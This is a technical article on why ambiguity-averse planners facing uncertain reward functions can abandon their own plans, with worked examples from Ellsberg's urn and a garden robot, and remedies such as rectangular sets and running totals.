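# Dynamic inconsistency in ambiguity-averse planning under reward uncertainty

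## Planning when the true reward function is unknown

An agent plans under reward uncertainty when it knows how its actions change the world but not which of several reward functions measures success. If the agent is also ambiguity-averse, it gives up some average reward for a plan whose value depends less on which candidate is the true reward function. A known defect of this kind of planning is dynamic inconsistency. The agent can choose a plan, reach a situation the plan provided for, and then prefer to do something else, although it has learned nothing new about the reward.

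Dynamic inconsistency arises in economic models of choice where people do not know the relevant probabilities, and in AI and operations research on robust planning, where an agent prepares for the worst member of a set of models. Researchers have proposed enlarging the set of candidate rewards until plans are consistent over time, committing to the first plan, changing how the agent updates or looks ahead, or dropping the caution and maximising expected reward. These approaches differ in how much reward the agent gives up and in how hard they are to compute.

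### Decision processes and the occupancy measure

The usual model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. A reward function r(s,a) gives a number for taking action a in state s. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. In general it may use the whole history of states and actions, while a stationary policy uses only the current state. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1. Because the return depends on chance, the usual measure of a policy π is its expected return, R(π, r).

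When the reward function is known, a single stationary deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, a classical result that Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. An agent that follows this policy never reaches a state where recalculating would give it a reason to switch to another policy.

In this example, a robot looks after a garden and is always either on the lawn or in its shed. On the lawn, it can mow or trim carefully around the edges. After either action, its battery runs low with probability ½ and it goes to the shed; otherwise it stays on the lawn. In the shed it recharges, and it returns to the lawn at the next step. The robot starts on the lawn, and γ is ½, which is unrealistically low but keeps the arithmetic short.

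The occupancy measure d(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, so that a visit at step t counts for γ^t. Write L for the robot's discounted visits to the lawn and S for those to the shed. The starting visit to the lawn counts 1, and every later visit follows from a visit one step earlier, at half the weight:

L = 1 + ½ (½ L + S)  and  S = ½ · ½ L

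The solution is L = 1.6 and S = 0.4. They add up to 2, which is the total weight of all time steps, 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on. The expected return then takes a very simple form:

R(π, r) = Σ d(s,a) · r(s,a), summed over all states and actions

The expected return is the sum, over all time steps, states and actions, of γ^t times the probability of being in s and taking a at step t, times r(s,a). Because r(s,a) is the same at every step, it comes out of the sum over time, and its coefficient is d(s,a). If the robot always mows, and mowing earns 5 and recharging 0, its return is 1.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 8.

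The formula is linear in the reward, so the return under the average of two reward functions is the average of the two returns. The occupancy measure depends on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on r, so one can compute it once and use it to evaluate the policy under any number of candidate rewards. Dividing d(s,a) by the total for state s gives the probability that a stationary policy with this occupancy measure takes a in s. Grand-Clément shows that every policy, including those that use the whole history, shares its occupancy measure with some stationary policy, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing d.

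### Why there would be more than one candidate

A designer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind and checks that it leads to the right behaviour there. Many other reward functions would have led to the same behaviour in those situations but quite different behaviour elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and counting two reward functions as equally likely if they produce similar behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. In its example, the designer of a navigation robot considers grass and dirt but forgets that lava might exist, so a reward that punishes lava fits the evidence as well as the one she wrote. Learning a reward from demonstrations leaves the same uncertainty, because infinitely many reward functions usually fit a set of demonstrations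 (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020, *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*).

Call each complete candidate a reward hypothesis. Suppose the garden's designer tested the robot on plain grass. Under hypothesis 1 only short grass matters, and mowing earns 5 while trimming earns 2. Under hypothesis 2 the owner wants to keep the wildflowers, so mowing earns 0 and trimming still earns 2. Recharging earns 0 either way. Multiplying by 1.6 gives the returns:

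| Policy on the lawn | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always mow | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Always trim | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Mow with probability 1/3, otherwise trim | 4.8 | 2.13 | 3.47 |

An important assumption here is that the robot sees states and its own actions but never a reward, so it cannot mow once and learn from the reward which hypothesis is true. Grand-Clément builds the same assumption into the definition of a history, and shows with a small example that an agent that did see its rewards could sometimes tell two hypotheses apart after a single step and do better from then on.

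### Risk, ambiguity and two ways to be cautious

The robot faces two kinds of uncertainty. The chance that its battery runs low after a given step is known, so that uncertainty is risk. Uncertainty about which reward function is true is ambiguity. Economists usually illustrate the difference with Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown mix. A bet on red is risky, with a known one-in-three chance of winning, while a bet on blue is ambiguous. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, distinguish aversion to ambiguity from aversion to risk. Brown and colleagues likewise distinguish between risk due to random transitions and risk due to not knowing the reward, and their method guards only against the second.

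Because of this separation, the agent calculates in a fixed order. It first takes an ordinary expectation over chance under each hypothesis, which gives one expected return per hypothesis. It applies caution only when it combines these returns.

An agent with no ambiguity aversion assigns a probability p_i to each hypothesis r_i and maximises the average return, Σ p_i R(π, r_i). Because return is linear in the reward function, this equals the return under the average reward function, so the agent can plan as if that were the only hypothesis. With even odds, the robot mows because mowing has an average return of 4, compared with 3.2 for the alternative.

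The maxmin criterion looks at the worst hypothesis only:

choose π to maximise min_i R(π, r_i)

Here the robot always trims, since 3.2 is the best return it can guarantee. Maxmin needs no probabilities for the hypotheses, which makes it attractive when nobody can defend a particular set of odds. Epstein and Schneider use Gilboa and Schmeidler's more general version, in which the agent maximises its lowest expected utility across a set of probability distributions.

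Smooth ambiguity aversion keeps the probabilities and bends the scale:

choose π to maximise Σ p_i φ(R(π, r_i))

The function φ is increasing and concave, so a loss under one hypothesis weighs more than an equal gain under another. If φ is a straight line, the agent maximises the average. If φ bends very sharply, the choice comes close to maxmin. With even odds and the square root for φ, the robot does best with the last policy in the table, which has an average square root of 1.83, against 1.79 for always trimming and 1.41 for always mowing. In the same garden with the same even odds, the robot always mows, mows a third of the time or never mows, depending on the criterion.

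### Averaging the worst share of a posterior

Suppose the designer does have a posterior, that is, probabilities for the hypotheses given the evidence. She may find the plain average too bold and maxmin too timid. Conditional value at risk is a common compromise. Fix a share α, and average the returns over the worst α of the posterior probability. (Brown and colleagues state the level the other way round, as a confidence level, so their 0.99 means the worst 1%.)

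When α = 0.8, the worst 80% of outcomes from always mowing consists of all of hypothesis 2, with probability 0.5 and return 0, and a further 0.3 of probability from hypothesis 1, with return 8. The average is (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 8) / 0.8 = 3. Trimming gives 3.2, so the robot trims. It switches to mowing when α exceeds 5/6.

There is another way to get the same number. Let an imaginary opponent redistribute the posterior so as to hurt the agent, on condition that no hypothesis ends up with more than 1/α times its original probability:

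CVaR_α = min over w of Σ w_i R(π, r_i), where 0 ≤ w_i ≤ p_i/α and the w_i add up to 1

Because the sum is linear in the weights, the opponent minimizes it by giving the hypothesis with the lowest return as much weight as the cap permits, then the next lowest, and so on until the weights sum to 1. This multiplies the probability of the worst α share by 1/α and gives the rest zero weight. In the garden, the cap is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Hypothesis 2 gets 0.625 and hypothesis 1 gets the remaining 0.375, so the minimum is again 0.375 × 8 = 3. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives the capped minimum, and *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) gives the weights that attain it. Both apply them to returns that vary by chance, but the algebra is the same when returns vary by hypothesis.

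Because returns are linear in the reward function, a weighted sum of returns under different reward functions equals the return under their weighted average. An agent that averages returns over the worst share of its posterior is therefore a maxmin agent, which maximizes its minimum return over a set containing every mixture of the hypotheses that the cap allows. An agent with a posterior can thus still be reasoning about the worst case and face the problems that come with it.

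Blending the average return with the tail does not help either. Brown and colleagues maximise λ times the average return plus (1 − λ) times the conditional value at risk. This objective is also a minimum over weights, each a blend of the original posterior and one of the opponent's choices. They test it on a small machine-replacement problem with four states of wear, 2,000 sampled reward functions and a tail of 1%. At λ = 1 the best policy never replaces any parts, because doing nothing gives the highest average return. At λ = 0 it sometimes replaces parts in the second and third states and always does in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ give a much better tail for a slightly lower average return. This is a toy problem, but it shows how much the attitude to ambiguity can change the policy.

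### Consistency over time

Two properties that most people would want from a sensible planner turn out to conflict with some forms of caution.

Dynamic consistency means that a plan the agent prefers at the start is still the plan it prefers at every later point the plan can reach. Suppose someone decides on Monday to cycle to work on Friday if it is dry and to take the train if it rains. If it rains on Friday and she now prefers to cycle, she is dynamically inconsistent, because nothing has changed except the rain, which her plan allowed for. Epstein and Schneider state the property as an axiom: if two plans agree up to now, and the agent will find one at least as good as the other at the next step whatever happens, then she must find it at least as good today. They concede that the axiom may be limiting. Without it, though, a theory does not explain what the person does unless it adds an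 account of how conflicts between her Monday and Friday preferences are resolved.

Consequentialism is the rule that a choice depends only on what can still happen. A traveller whose flight left on time chooses dinner from what her destination offers, regardless of what she would have eaten had the airline cancelled the flight. Epstein and Schneider also assume this, in their first axiom. An agent that replans, solving the decision problem afresh from its current state, satisfies consequentialism automatically, because the branches it did not take are no longer part of the problem. An agent that maximises expected reward is both consequentialist and dynamically consistent. An ambiguity-averse agent may have to choose between the two properties.

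### Coupled and rectangular sets

For a maxmin agent, whether the conflict can arise depends on the shape of the set of reward hypotheses. Epstein and Schneider proved the corresponding theorem for sets of probabilities. Two states are enough to illustrate this. Let x be the unknown reward in the first state and y the unknown reward in the second, so that each hypothesis is a point (x, y) in the plane.

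Suppose the agent knows that the rewards x and y at two states lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The possible points form a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). This set is coupled, since fixing x fixes y. The square in which x and y can each take any value from 0 to 1 is rectangular, because each reward can vary independently of the other. It is the smallest rectangular set that contains the segment, which makes it the segment's rectangular hull. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, define the hull as the intersection of all rectangular sets that contain the original one.

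The segment and the square give different worst-case returns. A policy with an occupancy of 1 in each state has a return of x + y, which is always 1 on the segment but can fall to 0 on the square. It reaches 0 at the corner (0, 0), a reward function that was not among the original hypotheses.

A set is rectangular if combining one member's values at some states with another member's values at the other states always gives a member of the set. Grand-Clément gives this test for uncertain transition probabilities, and it also works for rewards. The segment fails because combining (1, 0) and (0, 1) can give (0, 0), which is not on the segment.

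In practice, we should expect the uncertain rewards of different states to be coupled. Brown and colleagues describe rewards as weights on observable features, so if red flooring has one unknown weight, that weight sets the reward on every red tile. Gadot and colleagues study coupling that comes from an overall limit on error. Their set contains every reward function within a fixed distance of a reference function. Because the distance is measured over all states and actions together, a large error in one place leaves less room for error elsewhere. With two states and Euclidean distance, the set is a disc. In the garden example, only the lawn's reward is uncertain, so the set is already rectangular and a maxmin robot that starts out trimming has no reason to stop.

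## Why a cautious plan is dropped partway through

A cautious agent may drop its plan when the same hypothesis is unfavorable at one point in the plan and favorable at another. No hypothesis switches like this in the garden. Economists usually demonstrate this change of plan with Ellsberg's urn, where the unknown is a probability rather than a reward.

### The urn with a message halfway

In Epstein and Schneider's version of the urn with 30 red balls and 60 blue or green ones, the agent learns about a drawn ball in two stages. Halfway through, it is told whether the ball is green, and at the end it sees the colour. The chance of red is 1/3. The agent believes that the chance of blue, b, is between 1/6 and 1/2, so the chance of green is 2/3 − b.

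At the start, the agent compares two bets that each pay 1 if they win. Red-or-green wins with probability 1 − b, which is 1/2 in the worst case. Blue-or-green wins with probability 2/3 whatever b is, because fewer blue balls mean more green ones. A maxmin agent therefore prefers blue-or-green.

Suppose it learns that the ball is not green. It applies Bayes' rule to each value of b, so the chance of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + b) and the chance of blue becomes b/(1/3 + b). Red-or-green now wins only if the ball is red, and its worst case is b = 1/2, where the chance of winning is 2/5. Blue-or-green wins only if the ball is blue, and its worst case is b = 1/6, where the chance is 1/3.

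| Bet | Worst case at the start | After "not green" | After "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-or-green | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Red-or-green | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1 |

The agent now prefers the bet it rejected. If it hears "green" instead, both bets are sure to win and it has no preference. At the start it ranks red-or-green lower, although it knows that it will rank that bet at least as high as the other bet after either message, and strictly higher after one of them. Epstein and Schneider's consistency axiom forbids this pattern.

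This happens because the 2/3 is the sum of two parts, and one rises as the other falls. If b is 1/6, the ball is green half the time, so green contributes 1/2 and blue contributes 1/6. If b is 1/2, green contributes 1/6 and blue contributes 1/2. Green therefore makes up for any shortage of blue balls. Once the agent learns that the ball is not green, green can no longer do this, and a shortage of blue balls hurts the agent.

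The reversal does not depend on the bounds on b. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, let b run from 0 to 2/3 and recast the urn as a choice between climate policies, with low, medium and high climate sensitivity in place of red, blue and green. At the start, the policy that matches blue-or-green guarantees 2/3 of the prize in expectation, and the policy that matches red-or-green guarantees 1/3. Once the government learns that sensitivity is not high, the first guarantee falls to 0 and the second stays at 1/3. They also compare blue-or-green with a bet on red alone. Neither is ambiguous at the start, because their odds are known to be 2/3 and 1/3. The message "not green" makes both bets ambiguous, with worst cases of 0 and 1/3, so the agent then prefers red.

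Anyone with Ellsberg's preferences must give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency, whether or not she follows the maxmin rule or updates each probability separately. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues this using an investor who bets on the outcome of a drug trial, but the argument also works with the urn. Ellsberg's typical chooser prefers blue-or-green to red-or-green, and also prefers red alone to blue alone. After she learns "not green", red-or-green is the same bet as red alone, and blue-or-green is the same bet as blue alone. If she is a consequentialist, she must now rank both pairs the same way. If she is also dynamically consistent, she must have ranked them the same way at the start, but she did not.

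Hill himself rejects the conclusion. The argument assumes that the investor expects to hear exactly one of two reports, that the drug performed badly or that it did not. But she might think the company will say nothing or publish everything. Her initial preference then covers several later choices, and it can agree with some and disagree with others without inconsistency. Hill proves that if she does expect exactly those two reports, consistency forces her beliefs into Epstein and Schneider's rectangular form, and people with such beliefs do not have Ellsberg's preferences.

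This is a fair defence of a person whose expectations an economist has guessed. It is much weaker for a planner in a Markov decision process, because the planner's model lists every state it can reach and everything it can observe. If such a planner has a coupled set and reverses its preferences, a misunderstanding about what it expected cannot explain the reversal.

### The coin example

The message in the urn example is also evidence, since a ball is more likely to be "not green" when there are more blue balls. The reversal can also happen without learning, as a simpler example shows. A fair coin sends a robot to room A or room B, where it can act boldly or safely. Acting safely earns 0.4 in either room under both hypotheses. Acting boldly earns 1 in A and 0 in B under hypothesis 1, and 0 in A and 1 in B under hypothesis 2. The robot observes no rewards, and the coin is fair under both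 hypotheses, so the robot learns nothing about which hypothesis is true.

The expected returns before the coin lands are:

| Plan | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold in both rooms | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bold in A, safe in B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Safe in A, bold in B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Safe in both rooms | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The maxmin plan is to act boldly in both rooms, which gives a return of 0.5 in either case. Randomising cannot beat it. If the robot acts boldly with probability a in room A and c in room B, its two possible returns are 0.4 + 0.3a − 0.2c and 0.4 − 0.2a + 0.3c. Their average is 0.4 + 0.05(a + c), which is at most 0.5, and the lower return cannot exceed the average.

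The coin lands and the robot is in room A. If it replans, it compares a bold action that could earn 0 with a safe one that earns 0.4, and chooses the safe one. In room B the hypotheses are swapped, and the same reasoning would lead it to the safe action again. By replanning, the robot earns 0.4 under both hypotheses (the last row of the table), while its first plan would have earned 0.5 under both.

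This is worse than what happens in the urn, because the robot's expected return before the coin lands is lower whichever hypothesis is true. An agent that switches in the urn after "not green" wins with probability 1 − b overall, which is between 1/2 and 5/6. That is below 2/3 if there are many blue balls and above it if there are few. The robot's loss in expected return can also be much larger than 0.1. The same reversal happens for any safe reward above 0 and below 0.5, so a replanner would give up an expected 0.5 for a safe reward of 0.01.

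### Two worst cases that cannot both be true

The replanner treats hypothesis 2 as the worst case in room A and hypothesis 1 as the worst case in room B, so it behaves as if acting boldly earned 0 in both rooms, which is true under neither hypothesis. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (Epstein and Ji, 2019) gives the same explanation for agents that learn over time. An agent that replans responds to the worst case at its current position, and the worst cases at different positions need not come from one prior. The original plan is evaluated against a single worst case throughout.

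Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, describe the difference as two games against a bookie who wants the agent to lose. In the first game, the bookie picks a probability distribution before the agent makes an observation. In the second, he picks after seeing the same observation as the agent. In the robot's case, the bookie picks a hypothesis and the observation is the room. If he has to pick before the coin lands, he can hold the robot to 0.5 but no lower. If he picks after seeing the room, he can always choose the hypothesis under which acting boldly earns nothing there, so the best the robot can get is 0.4. The robot makes its original plan as if it were playing the first game, but replans as if it were playing the second.

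Grünwald and Halpern conclude that there is no real inconsistency as long as the agent keeps track of which game it is playing, because the best strategy in either game is the same before and after the observation. For reward uncertainty, it seems clear that the right game is the one in which the bookie does not wait for the coin, because the coin cannot change what the designer wanted from the robot.

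A cautious agent can know in advance that it will drop its plan. Suppose it must guess whether an unknown quantity is 0 or 1, and it knows that the answer is 1 with probability 2/3. It will see a signal before guessing, but it has no idea how the signal relates to the answer. Before seeing the signal, its best plan is to guess 1 every time and be wrong 1/3 of the time. After seeing the signal, the probability that the answer is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, so the cautious choice is to guess 0 or 1 with equal probability and be wrong half the time. The switch happens whatever the signal is, which is why the agent can predict it.

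They also work through the Monty Hall problem. One of three doors hides a car, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 2 or door 3 to reveal a goat. The contestant may then switch to the remaining door. She does not know how the host chooses between doors 2 and 3 when the car is behind door 1. Switching wins 2/3 of the time however he chooses, so it is the best plan even if it has a small cost.

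Suppose the contestant has picked door 1, the host opens door 2, and she replans. If he always opens door 2 when he can, the car is behind door 1 half the time, so she may be paying to switch without improving her odds. If he never opens door 2 when he can avoid it, the car is certainly behind door 3, and she loses by staying. The maxmin compromise is to switch about half the time. If he opens door 3 instead, she reasons the same way with the doors swapped. In both cases, her worry about switching is that the host favours the door he opened, but no single habit favours both doors. She wins about half the time, instead of the two-thirds she would win by always switching.

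A coupled set makes these reversals possible but does not guarantee them. Grünwald and Halpern give an example with a fair coin and two hypotheses under which the payoffs are completely different but do not depend on the coin. In the robot's terms, acting boldly would earn 1 in both rooms under hypothesis 1 and 0 in both rooms under hypothesis 2. The set is still coupled, since the reward in A determines the reward in B. But hypothesis 2 is the worst case in both rooms, so the robot plans to play safe and then does. A reversal requires the payoffs in one room to offset those in the other.

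### Whether changing one's mind is a mistake

Some theorists don't think the replanner needs correcting. Bastianello and colleagues quote Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who think that an ambiguity-averse person who learns "not green" might reasonably prefer to bet on red, the less ambiguous colour. They find dynamic consistency compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect. The robot's choice in room A is as ambiguous as a choice can be, so by this standard it may reasonably play safe.

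It is true that a robot that plays once and lands in A might earn 0 by acting boldly, and that it cannot collect what it would have earned in B. The loss of 0.1 is an average over the coin flip, but so was the robot's objective from the start. If the designer runs a thousand such robots, about half go to each room. Acting boldly then earns about 500 in total under either hypothesis and replanning earns 400, so she has reason to question the caution.

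Epstein and Ji defend consistency as a standard for advice. They find it unclear why anyone would recommend a criterion that produces plans the agent will not follow, and then recommend that the agent outwit its later selves. Statisticians object that surprises are inevitable and a good method should allow for them. Epstein and Ji agree that an agent should reoptimise after a surprise, but they require consistency only for events that the plan already provided for, such as the coin.

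Epstein and Schneider concede, with the urn in mind, that their axiom may be limiting. They trace the difficulty to bets that the next piece of news does not settle. Learning "not green" narrows the colour to red or blue but does not settle which. When the agent can never observe a reward, no news ever settles which hypothesis is true. By their diagnosis, reward uncertainty is therefore a hard case unless the set happens to be rectangular.

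### The corridor example

In the coin example, the robot visits only one of the rooms. Here it visits both, first A and then B, with the same rewards. We ignore discounting for now.

| Plan | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold in A, bold in B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bold in A, safe in B | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Safe in A, bold in B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Safe in A, safe in B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

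The robot's first plan is to be bold in both rooms, which earns 1 under each hypothesis. It acts boldly in A and walks on to B. If it replans there and looks only at the reward still to come, acting boldly has a worst case of 0 and playing safe guarantees 0.4, so it plays safe. It ends with 1.4 under hypothesis 1 or 0.4 under hypothesis 2. This time replanning does help under hypothesis 1, but the worst case, which the robot set out to protect, falls from 1 to 0.4. Playing safe in both rooms would have guaranteed 0.8.

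An agent that maximises average reward can ignore sunk costs, because what it has already earned adds the same amount to the average of every remaining option. When an agent instead maximises its minimum total reward over hypotheses, past earnings can change which option is best, because they may differ between hypotheses. After acting boldly in A, for example, the robot has earned 1 if hypothesis 1 is true and 0 if hypothesis 2 is true. An action in B that earns 0 under hypothesis 1 and 1 under hypothesis 2 then brings its total to 1 under both.

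The robot can avoid dropping the plan by keeping a running total of what it would have earned under each hypothesis. It doesn't need to observe any rewards to do this, because it knows what it did and each hypothesis specifies what that would have earned. It arrives in B with totals of 1 and 0. Acting boldly would bring them to 1 and 1, with a worst case of 1, while playing safe would bring them to 1.4 and 0.4, with a worst case of 0.4. The robot therefore acts boldly, as planned.

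With discounting, later rewards count for less, so after each step the robot adds the new reward to each total and divides by γ to express past rewards in the units of the current step. A maxmin agent needs only the differences between the totals, because adding the same amount to every total shifts every plan's worst case equally and leaves the agent's choice unchanged. With two hypotheses, it therefore has to remember one extra number.

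### Past rewards and unreached branches

Running totals don't help the robot in the coin example. When it enters room A it has earned nothing, so both totals are 0 and its problem is the same as it was without them. The insurance in that example comes from room B, which the robot will never visit.

The missing quantity still has the same form as a running total, but here it comes from a room the robot did not enter, whereas in the corridor it came from a room the robot had left. Under the first plan, room B contributes ½ × 0 = 0 under hypothesis 1 and ½ × 1 = 0.5 under hypothesis 2. Suppose the robot in A weights the reward of each of its options by the ½ chance of landing in A, then adds room B's contribution. Acting boldly gives 0.5 under both hypotheses, while playing safe gives 0.2 under hypothesis 1 and 0.7 under hypothesis 2. The robot now prefers to act boldly, as planned, because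 its worst case is 0.5 rather than 0.2.

A cautious replanner can go wrong by forgetting the reward it has already earned or by ignoring the branches it did not reach. Epstein and Schneider's first axiom excludes both kinds of information, since it lets a preference depend only on what a plan delivers from now on, given what the agent knows. Keeping a running total of reward lifts the restriction on past rewards but not the one on unreached branches, which is what most people mean by consequentialism.

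If the world is deterministic and the robot never randomises, the plan has only one path. The running totals plus the remaining rewards then add up to the full return under each hypothesis, so a robot that keeps the totals never has a reason to abandon its plan. The totals are not enough once chance plays a part, and the robot's own randomising counts as chance. Suppose a single room offers two bold actions, one that earns 1 only under hypothesis 1 and one that earns 1 only under hypothesis 2, with a safe action that earns 0.4 as before. Tossing a coin between the bold actions earns 0.5 in expectation under either hypothesis. But whichever action the coin selects could earn 0, so a robot that replans after the toss would rather toss again, and the same would happen after each new toss.

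Control theorists describe the same problem as a badly chosen state, where the state is whatever the decision maker has to know to choose well from here on. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, first consider a controller that minimises an expected total cost. Its best rule depends only on the current state, and replanning later gives the same rule. They then limit the probability of some outcome at the final time. Replanning from the current state alone no longer gives the original rule, because the limit depends on the probabilities of all the states the system could have reached, including those it did not. The plan becomes consistent again if the controller treats the probability distribution over states as its state.

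The worst-case return in the coin example also depends on the whole occupancy measure, which covers both rooms. A robot standing in room A controls only half of that measure.

Tracking a full probability distribution is demanding, and sometimes a planner can track much less. When the constraint is on an expected value, *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) shows that adding one state variable restores both dynamic programming and consistency. At each step, the controller chooses how the requirement will shift with each possible random event, and the added variable accumulates these shifts along the path that occurs. The variable works like a budget that the plan divides among the branches in advance, so a controller in one branch needs to know only that branch's share and does not have to reconstruct what would have happened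 in the others.

The robot could use the same device. Its first plan could send it into room A with a note that hypothesis 2 is already worth 0.5 to it. Some update rules that keep the plan have the same effect. The robot then follows its plan but violates consequentialism, because the note describes a room it will never enter. Two robots in identical positions in room A could act differently because their notes differ.

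### The same reversal with a gentler criterion

The reversal in the coin example also occurs under smooth ambiguity aversion, which takes every hypothesis into account. It therefore doesn't require the extreme pessimism of maxmin, which judges a plan only by its worst hypothesis.

Suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely and φ is the square root. Each score can be converted into a certainty equivalent, the sure return that would have the same score. Before the coin lands, being bold in both rooms returns 0.5 under each hypothesis, so its certainty equivalent is 0.5. Playing safe has a certainty equivalent of 0.4, so the robot plans to be bold.

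In room A, acting boldly returns 1 or 0. The average square root is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, so the certainty equivalent is 0.5² = 0.25. This is below the 0.4 from playing safe, so a robot that must choose one action plays safe. If it can randomise, it does slightly better by acting boldly one time in three, for a certainty equivalent of about 0.417. Either way it drops the plan. If it randomises like this in whichever room it reaches, its expected return before the coin lands is about 0.43 under both hypotheses, so it also does worse than under the plan, whichever hypothesis is true.

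The damage shrinks as φ gets closer to linear. With φ(x) = x^0.9, acting boldly in A has a certainty equivalent of 0.46, and a robot that cannot randomise keeps to its plan. A robot that can randomise departs from the plan slightly, acting boldly about 96% of the time. A robot that maximises expected reward has a linear φ, so it values acting boldly at 0.5 in either room and has no reason to change its plan.

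Keeping running totals again helps in the corridor. With totals of 1 and 0 on entering B, acting boldly has a certainty equivalent of 1 and playing safe has one of 0.82, so the robot carries on as planned. But this robot needs to know the totals themselves, not just the difference between them. Suppose it had earned 100 under both hypotheses and had only room A left to visit. A maxmin robot would still play safe, because its worst cases are 100 for acting boldly and 100.4 for playing safe. The square root function is almost linear near 100, so the smooth robot values acting boldly at about 100.5 and prefers it. If it forgot the 100, it would play safe again, even though the 100 is no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

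Smooth ambiguity aversion can also be dynamically inconsistent because of wealth that is the same under every hypothesis. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) find that this criterion can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism only under a condition similar in spirit to rectangularity, and in fewer situations than one might expect.

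## Making plans consistent by enlarging the set of reward functions

An agent that replans acts on whatever it prefers at the time. Unless it can commit to its original plan, it can mispredict its own behaviour and earn less reward as a result. Suppose the robot in the coin example may skip the coin toss and collect 0.45 instead. It values its plan to act boldly in both rooms at 0.5, so it chooses the toss. It then plays safe in whichever room it reaches and earns 0.4.

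One remedy is to make the agent's valuation today agree with its choices tomorrow. Epstein and Schneider consider an agent that cannot fully commit to a future course of action, and they want its preferences alone to determine what it does. They therefore keep both consequentialism and dynamic consistency, and look for beliefs that allow both.

Consistency might also settle how such an agent should learn. An agent with a single prior must update it by Bayes' rule to be dynamically consistent, which is a strong argument for the rule. Theorists had proposed several updating rules for agents with a set of priors but had not agreed on one. Epstein and Schneider assumed consistency partly to see whether it would determine which rule to use.

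Bastianello and colleagues add an argument from regret. They think it is reasonable to require that a rational agent never choose a policy that it will regret tomorrow no matter what it learns in between.

### Epstein and Schneider's theorem

Epstein and Schneider consider an agent that ranks its options by maxmin expected utility at every point and ignores branches it did not reach. They prove that such an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its set of priors is rectangular and it updates the set prior by prior, applying Bayes' rule to each prior separately and keeping all the results. The theorem also assumes that the agent's attitude to known risks stays the same over time and that every prior gives every possible event a positive probability.

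Rectangularity was defined above for rewards. The version for probabilities starts from the fact that any probability distribution splits into two parts. The next-step beliefs are the probabilities of the messages that the agent may receive next. The later beliefs are what the agent would think after each of those messages. Multiplying the parts together gives back the original distribution:

p(outcome) = Σ p(message) · p(outcome | message), summed over the messages

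An agent with several priors can also combine parts that come from different priors. With two possible messages, E and F, it could take the next-step beliefs of a prior m, the later beliefs of a prior p after E, and the later beliefs of a prior q after F:

m(E) · p(outcome | E) + m(F) · q(outcome | F)

Epstein and Schneider call the borrowed later beliefs "foreign", and Epstein and Ji call the operation pasting. A set of priors is rectangular if it already contains every distribution that pasting can produce. Since p, q and m may all be the same prior, pasting always reproduces the original members. A set can therefore be made rectangular by adding priors, without removing any.

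A rectangular set gives consistency because the worst later beliefs after one message are compatible with the worst later beliefs after any other. The agent can therefore find the worst case for a whole plan by finding the worst case in each branch and then the worst next-step beliefs. So a plan that is at least as good as another in every branch is also at least as good today.

Conversely, a consistent agent must be indifferent between a plan and the same plan with each branch replaced by a sure amount that it values equally. So it must value the plan today by working backwards with a separate worst case in each branch, which amounts to taking the worst case over all pasted distributions. Only one closed, convex set of priors can produce given maxmin preferences, so the agent's set must already contain the pasted distributions.

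### Pasting beliefs about the urn

Ellsberg's urn illustrates the pasted beliefs. As before, the chance b of blue is between 1/6 and 1/2, and the agent first learns whether the ball is green.

| Belief | Not green | Blue, if not green | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest blue balls, b = 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Most blue balls, b = 1/2 | 5/6 | 3/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
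| Pasted | 5/6 | 1/3 | 5/9 | 5/18 | 1/6 |

The last row takes its next-step beliefs from the second row and its later beliefs from the first. This pasted belief fits what the agent thinks about the message and what the agent would think after the message, but it conflicts with what the agent knows about the urn, because it gives red a 5/9 chance instead of 1/3.

Adding every pasted belief to the original set gives its rectangular hull, which Epstein and Schneider use in place of the original set. The bet on blue-or-green used to win with probability 2/3 under every belief, but under its new worst case, the pasted belief in the table, it wins with probability 4/9. The bet on red-or-green keeps its worst case of 1/2, so the agent now prefers it at the start and still prefers it after hearing "not green".

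The hull only recombines the old next-step and later beliefs, without adding new ones. Epstein and Schneider point out that it is the largest set with those next-step and later beliefs. In a two-stage problem like this one, an agent with the enlarged set therefore makes the same choice after the message as it would with the original set. Only its first plan changes, to the one the replanner would have ended up following.

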